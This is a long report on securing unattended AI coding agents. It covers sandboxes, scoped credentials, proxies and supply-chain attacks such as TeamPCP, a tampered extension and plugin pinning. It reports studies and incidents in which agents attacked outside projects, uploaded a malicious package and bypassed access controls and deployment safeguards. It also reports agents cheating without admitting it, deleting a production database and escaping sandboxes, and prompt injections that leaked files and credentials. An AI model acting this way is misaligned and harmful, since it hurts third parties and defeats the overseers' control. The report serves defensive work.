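The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters (classifiers) that normally block dangerous hacking activity so it could measure the models' full capabilities. Nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards this kind of behaviour, but the mistake doesn't fully explain it, because some agents went out of bounds even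 when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during the company's own tests. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, counts six affected runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. In one incident, a model built a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry's automatic defences removed it, according to a BleepingComputer report in AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets*. Willison adds that the package was up for about an hour and that those who ran it included a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them.

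Anthropic had told the agents in its tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Their behavior was therefore more excusable than that of the agents in AISI's tests. The usual safeguards were off here too. An agent that acts on its operator's mistaken description of the environment can do as much damage as one that disregards harm, but the remedy is different. Better isolation would have prevented these incidents whatever the model was like.

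*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built to test whether AISI's incident was a one-off. As in that incident, the classifiers were off. Each model got a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model made up the replies to every command, so no real system was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, delivered malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

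Two months later Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported results for eight models. They also read the models' reasoning to see why a model that held back had done so:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
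| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A score of zero therefore doesn't always justify the same confidence. GPT-5.5 never delivered anything, but it held back mostly because it saw no practical way to deliver it, and it might act differently if one appeared.

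The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are encouraging, but they could be too low. These models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's score could be too high, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the replies to its commands were fabricated, so it may have done things it wouldn't do to a real project.

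### From a hacking test to an ordinary build

The table is a poor forecast for the invoicing company, because these were hacking challenges and the agents were supposed to write attack code. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. An agent that has to send reminder emails gets no closer to its goal by attacking a stranger's project. It would normally also run with its classifiers on, and Souly and colleagues think these would probably have blocked much of what they saw. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about how far their findings extend beyond cybersecurity challenges.

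The percentages from AISI's simulated hacking test also shouldn't be carried over to an overnight build because the test doesn't seem to predict which of two models is safer at ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra behaved far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the test, but OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to do damaging things or get around controls in realistic office and browsing work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, describes a separate simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra drew 34 serious flags and Sol drew 73.

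There is also some direct evidence from programming work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. That setting is much closer to an overnight build than a hacking challenge is. However, the models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are now several generations old, and sabotaging research is not the same as leaving a backdoor in a product.

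On the other side, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out in Scientific American's article that agents from several developers took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. He says the developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to stop this and still haven't managed it. Mitchell's point explains why the agents chose hacking as their shortcut, but not why they went outside the limits of the task, which a coding agent can also do.

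An overnight agent will meet obstacles, such as a test that won't pass or a permission it doesn't have. It may try to get around them, as Astra did in two of Socket's flagged cases. In one, it altered a deployment script to get past a safeguard on the live system. In the other, it bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in the database. Nobody had authorised those accounts, so if a change like that shipped in a product, it would come very close to a backdoor as defined here, even though the agent was only trying to finish its task.

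Those cases are rare, with 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. At 40 tasks a night, the invoicing company would see one roughly every 40 nights if its tasks resembled the simulated ones, which they may not. Most of the flags would not involve the product's own code. This estimate is still a more sensible starting point than 29%.

Souly and colleagues also found that runs in the hacking tests often ended with the model failing to create an account on the code-hosting site. That obstacle would not stop an agent at the invoicing company, which already has an account and permission to change the code. If the agent ever decided that a hidden login would help, it could add one in the next pull request.

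So the tendency to get around whatever blocks the task probably transfers in a milder form, though the percentages probably don't. I expect the typical case to be an agent that weakens a check or leaves a login in place because it was stuck on a task, rather than one that sets out to give itself secret access.

Souly and colleagues also found a problem that applies directly to unsupervised work. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra misbehaved most often, it asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. There was no operator, and the test software replied with a standard message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated that message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. A team that uses this kind of automatic reply to keep its agents busy overnight is approving actions without knowing what they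 are. It is safer to pause a task until morning whenever the agent asks for permission, even if the company then has 37 finished changes instead of 40.

Clearer instructions also help. In the original scenarios, Astra delivered malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. That rate is still far too high for the sentence to be the only protection.

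Asking the agent what it did is less useful. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports on earlier AISI tests in which every model sometimes cheated, meaning it took an action that was prohibited or outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and the models often failed to admit it afterwards.

Asking an agent beforehand how it would act may not reveal the risk either. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would do real harm, but it attacked in every run they observed when they let it carry on with the task. Even after they added a section to its notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An agent that answers questions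 about security well may therefore still act differently during a long, difficult task.

### Whether an agent has shipped a backdoor by itself

As of November 2026, no confirmed case has come to light of an agent in normal use deliberately putting a backdoor into software without an outsider steering it.

None of the nearest cases involves an agent shipping malicious code to users in normal use. In Anthropic's case, a model published a malicious package that ran on real machines, but it did so during a hacking test. The malicious pull request in AISI's incident also came from a test, and the maintainer refused it. Cline's compromised version reached users in normal use, but somebody published it with a stolen token. Help Net Security mentions that an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian health service's statistics portal and read non-public files, but that incident didn't involve shipping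 code.

AISI wrote in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic later scanned a much larger set of its records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had picked out. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about (it had added one since July) and nothing else as serious. This is useful evidence that agents aren't routinely attacking strangers over the internet. But the first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it was not designed to find an agent that secretly added an extra login to the code it was working on.

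The absence of a confirmed case is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because there is so much code. If one in a million of September's 110 million agent-started pull requests contained a deliberate backdoor, there would be 110 from that month, and quite possibly nobody would have recognised any of them yet. The true rate could equally be zero. We can reasonably say that deliberate backdoors by agents are either very rare or very rarely noticed, while ordinary mistakes are common and easy to find. For now a team should probably put most of its effort into the mistakes, especially since a check that finds an unexplained login will find it whether the agent added it deliberately or by accident.

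Even a company that found a backdoor would have difficulty confirming that its agent left it on purpose. Suppose the invoicing company discovers a forgotten test login in last month's release. The code looks the same whether the agent forgot to remove the login or kept it to get past a permission check in a later task. Only the record of the agent's commands and reasoning might show which happened, so it makes sense to keep that record for as long as customers are using the version. Whoever reads the reasoning should be sceptical of it, since Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating, on bad evidence, that the target wasn't real. If the record suggests that the agent kept the login on purpose, the company should review everything else that agent changed.

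## Confining the agent while it works

The invoicing company can't be sure that its agents will ignore every hostile bug report, but it can limit beforehand what an agent could reach if it obeyed one. The usual way is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and systems a program can reach.

Having a person approve each action instead of confining the agent works badly, even when someone is awake to do it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention to each one as requests accumulated. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work freely within fixed limits, and the number of requests fell by 84%. Claude Code can also leave approvals to another model, but that model misses about 17% of the actions that go further than the user wanted,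 so it is useful inside a sandbox but a poor substitute for one.

### What the limits have to cover

An agent needs to read and change little besides the project it is working on. It doesn't need the developer's home folder, which often holds saved passwords and keys. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires blocking writes outside the agent's workspace. It also requires blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are, because programs outside the sandbox often run the commands in them.

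The limits have to apply to every program the agent starts, and a list of forbidden commands won't ensure that. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that weren't allowed to use git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, and used it through a Python script instead. If the operating system enforces the limit, it applies to the script too, whether the agent is malicious or just trying to finish its task.

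File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access can send out any secret it finds, while one with open file access can break out of the sandbox and regain network access. Open internet access also lets an agent harm strangers, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

A test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the limits can't rely on the model's judgement. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine setup work but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences inside the model are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the request. The invoicing company's task queue has the same weakness whenever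 an employee pastes in text from elsewhere. A sandbox that keeps the credentials out of reach, or blocks the outgoing connection, stops the theft whoever supplied the text.

The agent's time and spending need limits too. An agent can work all night on a bug it can't fix, and an attacker can write a bug report designed to make that happen. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns of inputs that deliberately use up computing power or paid requests, and recommends controls that interrupt long-running tasks. For routine jobs like the reminder email, the company might stop any task after an hour and cap what it can spend on the model. Both limits belong outside the sandbox, where the agent can't raise them to finish a task.

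### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine they share. The important part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file, use memory or contact the network. A flaw in a shared kernel can let a program inside the sandbox take control of the rest of the machine.

The lightest option is a set of rules that the operating system applies to an ordinary program. Claude Code's local sandbox works this way, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on Macs. A container goes further and gives the program its own view of the files and running processes, but the program still sends its requests to the host's kernel.

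gVisor puts a substitute kernel in between. This is an ordinary program that answers most requests itself and passes only a limited set to the real kernel. A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own, running on simulated hardware, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host. Small virtual machines, or micro-VMs, leave out most of the simulated hardware so that they start quickly.

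| Type | What it shares with the host | Main cost | What an escape usually takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel and the installed programs | Very little | A flaw in the kernel, or a gap in the rules |
| Container | The kernel | A short start-up | A flaw in the kernel, or a careless setting |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel's functions | Slower file and network work, and some programs don't run | A flaw in gVisor, and usually another in the host |
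| Micro-VM | The hardware and the hypervisor | Its own memory, and a short boot | A flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated hardware |

Careless settings deserve as much attention as software flaws. For instance, if code in a container can reach the control channel of the program that manages containers, it can start a new container with access to the whole machine without exploiting a kernel flaw.

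Containers are the most common choice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which also describes a commercial service whose micro-VMs boot in under 200 milliseconds. At that speed, the invoicing company's 40 boots would take less than eight seconds a night. Installing the product's packages takes longer. If it takes three minutes per task, 40 tasks need two hours of machine time, though the company can avoid most of that by installing the packages once and starting each task from a saved image.

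I would choose micro-VMs for an overnight build, because the agents run unfamiliar code for hours and the extra overhead is small. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and sharing a kernel becomes riskier as models get better at finding software flaws. But NVIDIA lists a separate kernel as recommended and network and file limits as mandatory, which seems the right order, because a micro-VM protects very little if the developer's home folder is attached to it. Anthropic reports that the standard parts of its sandboxes held up, while the parts it had built itself failed.

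Anyone buying a sandbox should also ask how it works. Willison (2026), who praised Anthropic's account when it came out in May, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, so he can't tell how far to trust those products.

### Setting up one task

Suppose an agent picks up the reminder-email task at 22:00. The company starts a new sandbox from its saved image and destroys the sandbox when the task ends. If the agent follows instructions in a hostile bug report and leaves a file behind, the file won't be there for the next task. This works only if nothing else carries over, such as notes the agent keeps between sessions or a store of reusable files like the one at Cline.

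The agent works on a copy of the repository inside the sandbox, so it can change files without affecting the original. The instruction and settings files in the copy should be read-only. When the agent finishes, the company takes one branch (a separate line of changes) out of the sandbox and deletes the rest.

To test the reminder, the agent needs invoices that are 14 days overdue, and a script can generate 500 fake ones. Copying the live database would be easier and would catch some faults that only appear with real data, but it would also expose every customer's records to an agent that reads strangers' bug reports. It is better to leave those faults for a person to find.

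All outgoing traffic then passes through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that refuses connections to any destination not on its allowlist. For this task, the list might contain the model's provider, the company's copy of the repository and its source of packages. During the day, a developer could approve an extra address when the agent asks. NVIDIA advises requiring approval every time, so that one approval doesn't cover later connections. At night, the proxy has to refuse any request that goes unanswered.

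The last part of the set-up is the log. The proxy and the program that manages the sandboxes should write their records where the agent can't change them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical agent with broad rights to install updates. When someone asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Such a deletion would be especially harmful after an overnight build, when the log is the only record of what the agent did.

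A virtual machine makes live monitoring harder. Companies that used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event records afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as watching live. The invoicing company should therefore have the sandbox send out its records as it runs. Otherwise, a warning at 02:10 won't arrive until the task is over.

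### How an approved site can carry data out

An allowlist controls where a connection goes. It doesn't control what the connection carries, or whose account is at the other end.

Anthropic learned from an outsider's report that Claude Cowork could leak a user's files through an approved address. The agent could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service for the product to work. An attacker could plant a file containing hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read the user's other files and uploaded them to that account. The proxy that enforced the address limit let the uploads through because they went to an approved address. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to pass only requests carrying the token issued to that session, so an attacker's key no longer works.

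Anthropic now thinks of each entry on an allowlist as permission to do anything possible at that address. By that standard, many ordinary allowlists allow far too much. If the invoicing company approves an entire public code-hosting site so that its agents can read documentation, a hijacked agent can also post whatever it has read to a stranger's project there. The company could instead approve only its own repository and keep a local copy of the documentation. Even a request to read a page can leak a little data, because the address itself can contain it. A short list is therefore safer than a long one, but the most dependable protection is to keep anything worth stealing out of the sandbox.

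The AI laboratories' own network limits failed in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A team can catch some mistakes in its own sandbox with a short test before each night's run. A harmless program inside the sandbox tries to open a forbidden file and reach a forbidden address, and if either attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start.

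### One credential for each job

A token can undo most of this confinement, because systems usually accept a token regardless of where the request comes from. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its main database this way on 24 April 2026. It was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* describes the agent's task as a routine one in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying things out. The agent sent a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, that request deleted the live database and all the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

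Afterwards the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, so it had evidently received them, but they hadn't stopped it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. The agent was working in staging, but its token had broad enough permissions to reach production. Railway's service then accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

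Accounts of the recovery differ. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive with helping to restore data, while TechSpot describes PocketOS rebuilding what it could by hand. A token that worked only in staging would have limited the damage to a test copy, and separate credentials for the backups would have helped too. A hijacked agent with a token that broad might have been able to do worse than delete data.

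At the invoicing company, the agent that writes code needs permission to push, or upload, changes to one branch. The company can arrange this the way Anthropic's web version of Claude Code does. The sandbox contains only a limited credential for talking to a proxy, so the agent never has the real GitHub token and can't leak it. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the right branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

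A separate identity should merge pull requests. It can belong to a simple program with no language model, which merges a pull request once the required checks have passed and never reads bug reports. A third identity builds and publishes the release, and only that identity can use the key that signs it. None of the three should be able to change its own permissions or create new tokens. If the company runs several writing agents, each needs its own identity so that every action in the log can be traced to the agent that took it.

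Tokens should also expire quickly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends credentials that stop working when the job is complete, and an hour is a sensible maximum for tasks of this size. A thief can keep a long-lived token and use it later. If Cline's token leaked during the suspected tampering, a one-hour lifetime would have meant it expired two weeks before anyone used it.

Token expiry does little against an agent that an attacker controls, since the agent can use its token immediately. The company then has to rely on the token's narrow scope.

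### Terok, a published design

Terok is an open-source environment that combines most of these measures. Vyskočil and colleagues, who built it at a German research centre, assume that people will want agents to run without supervision. They expect that most developers who must approve every step will eventually choose "allow all". They therefore trust the host machine and the container software, but not the agent, any instructions planted in what it reads, or the code it writes.

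Each task runs in its own container, with micro-VMs available as an experimental option. A firewall outside the container allows connections only to destinations the user has approved, and it logs connections. The agent needs the model provider's key for every request but could be tricked into revealing it, so a credential vault keeps the key outside the container and adds it to outgoing requests.

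The fourth safeguard is a git gateway, a private copy of the repository that the agent pushes to instead of the real one. The agent can push any number of times, but its work stays in the copy until the user forwards it.

The designers also list the risks they had in mind, and what Terok does about each:

| Risk | What Terok does |
|---|---|
| Mistakes, invented answers, planted instructions, or an agent that acts maliciously on its own | The container protects the developer's machine, and the user reviews the code |
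| Malicious packages | The container keeps them off the machine, and the user reviews what goes into the product |
| Malicious code in the product | The user reviews it at the gateway |
| An agent that behaves like a virus or backdoor on the developer's machine | The container shuts it in |
| Theft of data or keys | The container, firewall, gateway and vault each block a route |
| A model provider that reads the code or sends hostile commands | Nothing, though the user can run a model in-house |
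| Dependence on one provider | Terok works with several, and with in-house models |
| Developers forgetting how to program | Nothing |

The paper reports no attack tests, so it supports the design's logic but provides little evidence of how well the software withstands a determined attacker. It also does not cover escapes from the container or micro-VM.

The harder problem for an overnight build is that "the user reviews" appears so often in the table. Vyskočil and colleagues assume that somebody will check the code at the gateway, and they agree with earlier research that a human reviewer should stay. They concede that this checking is difficult, especially if the agent is hiding something. Terok has no other safeguard against malicious code in the product, so a company that releases at 06:00 with nobody watching has to replace the person at the gateway with automatic checks.

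### What the security agencies advise

The Australian guidance carries some weight because six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency, announced it on 1 May. Much of it matches the set-up above, including minimal permissions, separate agents for separate functions, and logs that agents can't write to. The agencies also want each permission checked when the agent uses it. A check made only at start-up can leave an agent with permissions it should have lost hours earlier.

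They want a person to approve actions where an error would be serious, such as deleting important records, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Many companies that run overnight builds are less strict on both points. They can follow this advice in an unattended pipeline by having it refuse such actions until morning.

They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Sending unread code to 3,000 customers' machines, where it handles their invoices, is hard to describe as low-risk. The invoicing company could argue that its later checks bring the risk down, but it should know that it would be going against current advice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (October 2026) instead recommends that review and approval increase with the risk of the code.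 It contrasts an internal tool that handles no sensitive data with code that controls logins. The invoicing product contains changes of both kinds.

### What a hijacked agent could reach

Suppose that at 02:00 an attacker uses a planted bug report to take control of a company's agent. In one scenario, the agent runs on a senior developer's computer under her account, so it can open the customer-support database, merge code and publish releases, just as she can. In the other, the company has confined the agent as described above.

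| What the agent might try to reach | Under the developer's account | In the confined set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Everything saved on her computer | A short-lived credential for one branch |
| Customers' records | The support database | 500 invented invoices |
| Other machines | The office network and the whole internet | The few addresses on the allowlist |
| The main version of the code | Can change it directly | Can only propose a change |
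| The 06:00 release | Can publish its own version | Can't publish |
| Later tasks that night | Can leave files for them to find | Can affect them only through merged code |
| The log | Can delete what is on her computer | Can't alter it |
| The code for its own task | Can write anything | Can write anything |

The attacker is equally likely to take control of an agent in both versions, but the cleanup at 09:00 would differ. In the first, the company has to replace every credential the developer had, find out whether anyone copied the customer records, and doubt any log from her computer. In the second, the agent's token has already expired, and if the planted code hasn't merged, the company can remove it by deleting one branch.

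### The code still gets out

The last row of the table is the same in both columns because an agent's job is to produce code that leaves the sandbox. A proxy can check which branch the code is going to, but code that adds an administrator login reaches that branch the same way as code that sends a reminder email. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes the risk of manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility.

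The agent's code also runs outside its sandbox when CI tests execute it, often on a machine with its own credentials. A hijacked agent that can't reach the release token from its sandbox could write a test that looks for the token on the CI machine. The company should run tests on unmerged changes in a sandbox as strict as the agent's, without any credentials that could merge or publish.

Even then, the sandbox does not distinguish a planted login from a requested feature. If the login passes the automatic checks, the company's merging program will accept it, it will be signed with the company's release identity, and 3,000 customers will install it.

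## Controlling the packages, plugins and tools the agent installs

Much of the code in the 06:00 release comes from packages that strangers wrote and published. The sandbox has to let these packages in because the product won't run without them. A malicious package can reach all 3,000 customers even if the agents write no bad code.

### What one install command brings in

Suppose the agent working on reminder emails needs a package that calculates due dates. It runs an install command that names only that package. The package manager, the program that fetches packages, downloads it, then every package it depends on, then everything those depend on. If each package depended on six others and the chain went three levels down, the command would fetch 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 packages. Real totals vary a lot because packages share many of their dependencies and plenty have none, but hundreds is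 ordinary for a web application.

Many package managers also let a package run its own script during installation. Some packages legitimately need this, for example to compile code for the machine they are installed on. But the script runs immediately, with the permissions of whoever ran the install command, so a malicious one can finish running before the agent uses the package and before there is a pull request to review. The compromised version of Cline had an extra installation step that worked this way.

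A developer who types the install command during the working day might notice that the package's name looks odd, find that it is three days old, and ask a colleague about it. Agents don't pause to make these checks. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that coding agents install dependencies themselves, and that the scope for harm grows dramatically when people accept changes automatically. Coker (2026) reports in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* that Google's threat researchers think faster development with AI has probably reduced scrutiny of outside packages. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is very likely right about a pipeline that nobody watches.

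The pause mainly protected against wrong package names. It did little against a malicious new version of a widely trusted package, which is how the largest attack described here worked.

### TeamPCP and the trusted packages

In March 2026 a criminal group, TeamPCP, compromised several trusted tools one after another. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the start to 19 March, when the group compromised Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner. The campaign then spread to npm packages and a scanner from the security company Checkmarx. On 24 March two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many companies' language models, appeared on PyPI. Two malicious versions of another package, Telnyx, followed on 27 March.

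LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, the attackers obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM through this use of Trivy. Trend Micro says they skipped the project's usual release process on GitHub and uploaded straight to PyPI, so reading the source on GitHub would probably have revealed nothing. Many teams had LiteLLM without having chosen it, because other tools, including coding agents, install it as a dependency.

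The malware collected credentials, but a programming mistake made it start copies of itself endlessly. This crashed a machine at FutureSearch, whose researchers then investigated and exposed the malware. Trend Micro thinks the theft would still be going on without that mistake. According to PyPI (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the package was quarantined, which blocked further downloads, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. Between the report and the quarantine, according to Integrity360, the attackers flooded the public warning on GitHub with spam and used maintainers' accounts to close it.

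lilMONSTER, a security consultancy, gives a total of more than 119,000 downloads for the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx versions. LiteLLM has about 3.4 million downloads on a normal day, or roughly 360,000 in 2 hours 32 minutes. If that day was typical, about two-thirds of the people and machines downloading LiteLLM in that window got something else, presumably because they had asked for a particular older version. PyPI found that 40–50% of installs didn't specify a version.

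Google tracks the same group as UNC6780, according to Verdict's *Google’s threat unit confirms first AI-driven large-scale exploit*. In a warning of 8 September 2026, summarised by Coker, Google describes two of the group's methods. The group steals tokens from the memory of CI machines and uses them to publish package versions that pass automated trust checks, so a package from a valid publisher may still be unsafe. Its malware also plants or alters files in the hidden project folders where coding assistants keep their settings. Deleting the package leaves those files in place, and the next agent to open the project may load them. Google expects imitators, partly because the group's malware is now public.

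An attacker who controls an agent can also make it suggest a malicious package. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) relays a report by the security firm Mandiant about an intrusion at a software company. The attacker took over a live session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned package from PyPI. After the package stole the company's tokens, the attacker released a worm that spread to about 100 internal repositories and poisoned one of the company's own packages.

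### Package names that a model invents

A language model sometimes produces a package name that sounds right but doesn't exist. This is normally harmless, because the install fails and the agent tries something else. It becomes dangerous if an attacker has asked a similar model similar questions, noted which invented names keep coming up, and published a package under one of them. The install then succeeds, with no error to alert the agent.

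Trent mentions research that found large numbers of invented names an attacker could register. But no well-documented theft using such a name seems to be public, so this route is much less proven than TeamPCP's. A rough calculation with guessed numbers suggests why such thefts might be rare. Say the invoicing company's agents ask for two unfamiliar packages a night, invent one name in 200, and attackers have registered one invented name in 50. The company would then install a malicious package about once in 5,000 nights, or 14 years. Better models should invent fewer names, especially if the agent looks up a package before installing it, but the share of invented names that attackers have registered could rise within weeks if they began making money this way.

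One of two real incidents that come close happened during Anthropic's tests, when Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. Trent explains that the fictional test company's setup instructions referred to a package that didn't exist, and the model registered that name. Here the test materials supplied the made-up name and the model acted as the attacker.

The other incident involved no language model. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* reports that Cursor and two other AI code editors had inherited settings that recommended extensions under names nobody had registered on the marketplace those editors used. Koi, a security company, claimed the names itself and uploaded harmless placeholders. One had no icon and a description saying it was a placeholder, yet it got more than 500 installs. Those users could have stopped to check, so the daytime pause is probably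 a weaker protection than it sounds.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

Coding agents and editors are downloaded software too, and many update themselves. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from about 02:27 to 13:35 Pacific time. Cursor estimated that up to 5,000 users were affected (Reuters, *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, 2026).

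The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes how it added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine, then opened a connection the attacker could use to get back in. It also sent out the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like passwords and keys, which the attacker could use to choose which machines to target. Remote login probably failed on most Macs and Windows machines because turning it on required administrator rights. The key and the start-up programs still remained, even after a user uninstalled the extension.

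Cursor removed the extension, closed the whole marketplace, changed its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) lists two malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. Some early reports named only 2.1.313, so a team checking its machines should look for both. The article also cites Microsoft as saying that Anthropic confirmed nobody had breached its systems.

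It is less clear how the tampered version got into the marketplace. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* notes that Cursor hadn't explained it. Researchers at the security firm Phorion said they had found the extension on Open VSX, a separate public marketplace, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that Open VSX was compromised. Open VSX had a problem with leaked publishing tokens a year earlier, which Barbero (2025) acknowledges in *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, but no public evidence connects the two events.

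Overnight agents usually run without an editor, so this extension might never have reached the invoicing company's sandboxes. It could still have reached the laptop of a developer who is allowed to change the pipeline's settings, which would be worse. Sharma commented on the case, "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real." He recommends watching what tools do, since a coding extension shouldn't be adding login keys.

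### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Agents can be extended with plugins, which add functions, and skills, which bundle instructions and scripts for a kind of task. Both usually run with all the agent's permissions. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which 13.4% of the skills examined had at least one critical issue, and a larger analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000 (under 0.2%). Most of the problems therefore seem to come from carelessly written skills rather than malicious ones, but an agent that chooses its own skills overnight could install either kind.

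The usual protection is pinning, in which someone reviews a plugin and records the identifier of the exact version they reviewed. In git this identifier is a hash calculated from the contents, so any change to the code gives a different hash. The agent should then keep running the reviewed code, whatever the plugin's owner does later.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't check that the code they received had the right fingerprint. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins in the background by default, so the swapped code could reach a plugin that a user had installed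 months before.

An attacker could publish a useful plugin and turn it malicious later, or take over the repository of one that people already trusted. In earlier research, AIR built a skill that reached more than 26,000 agents. AIR also counted 925 skills in use that were open to hijacking or were no longer under their original maintainers' control. AIR has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a plugin marketplace and says its customers were safe, but two vendors' fixes support the main finding.

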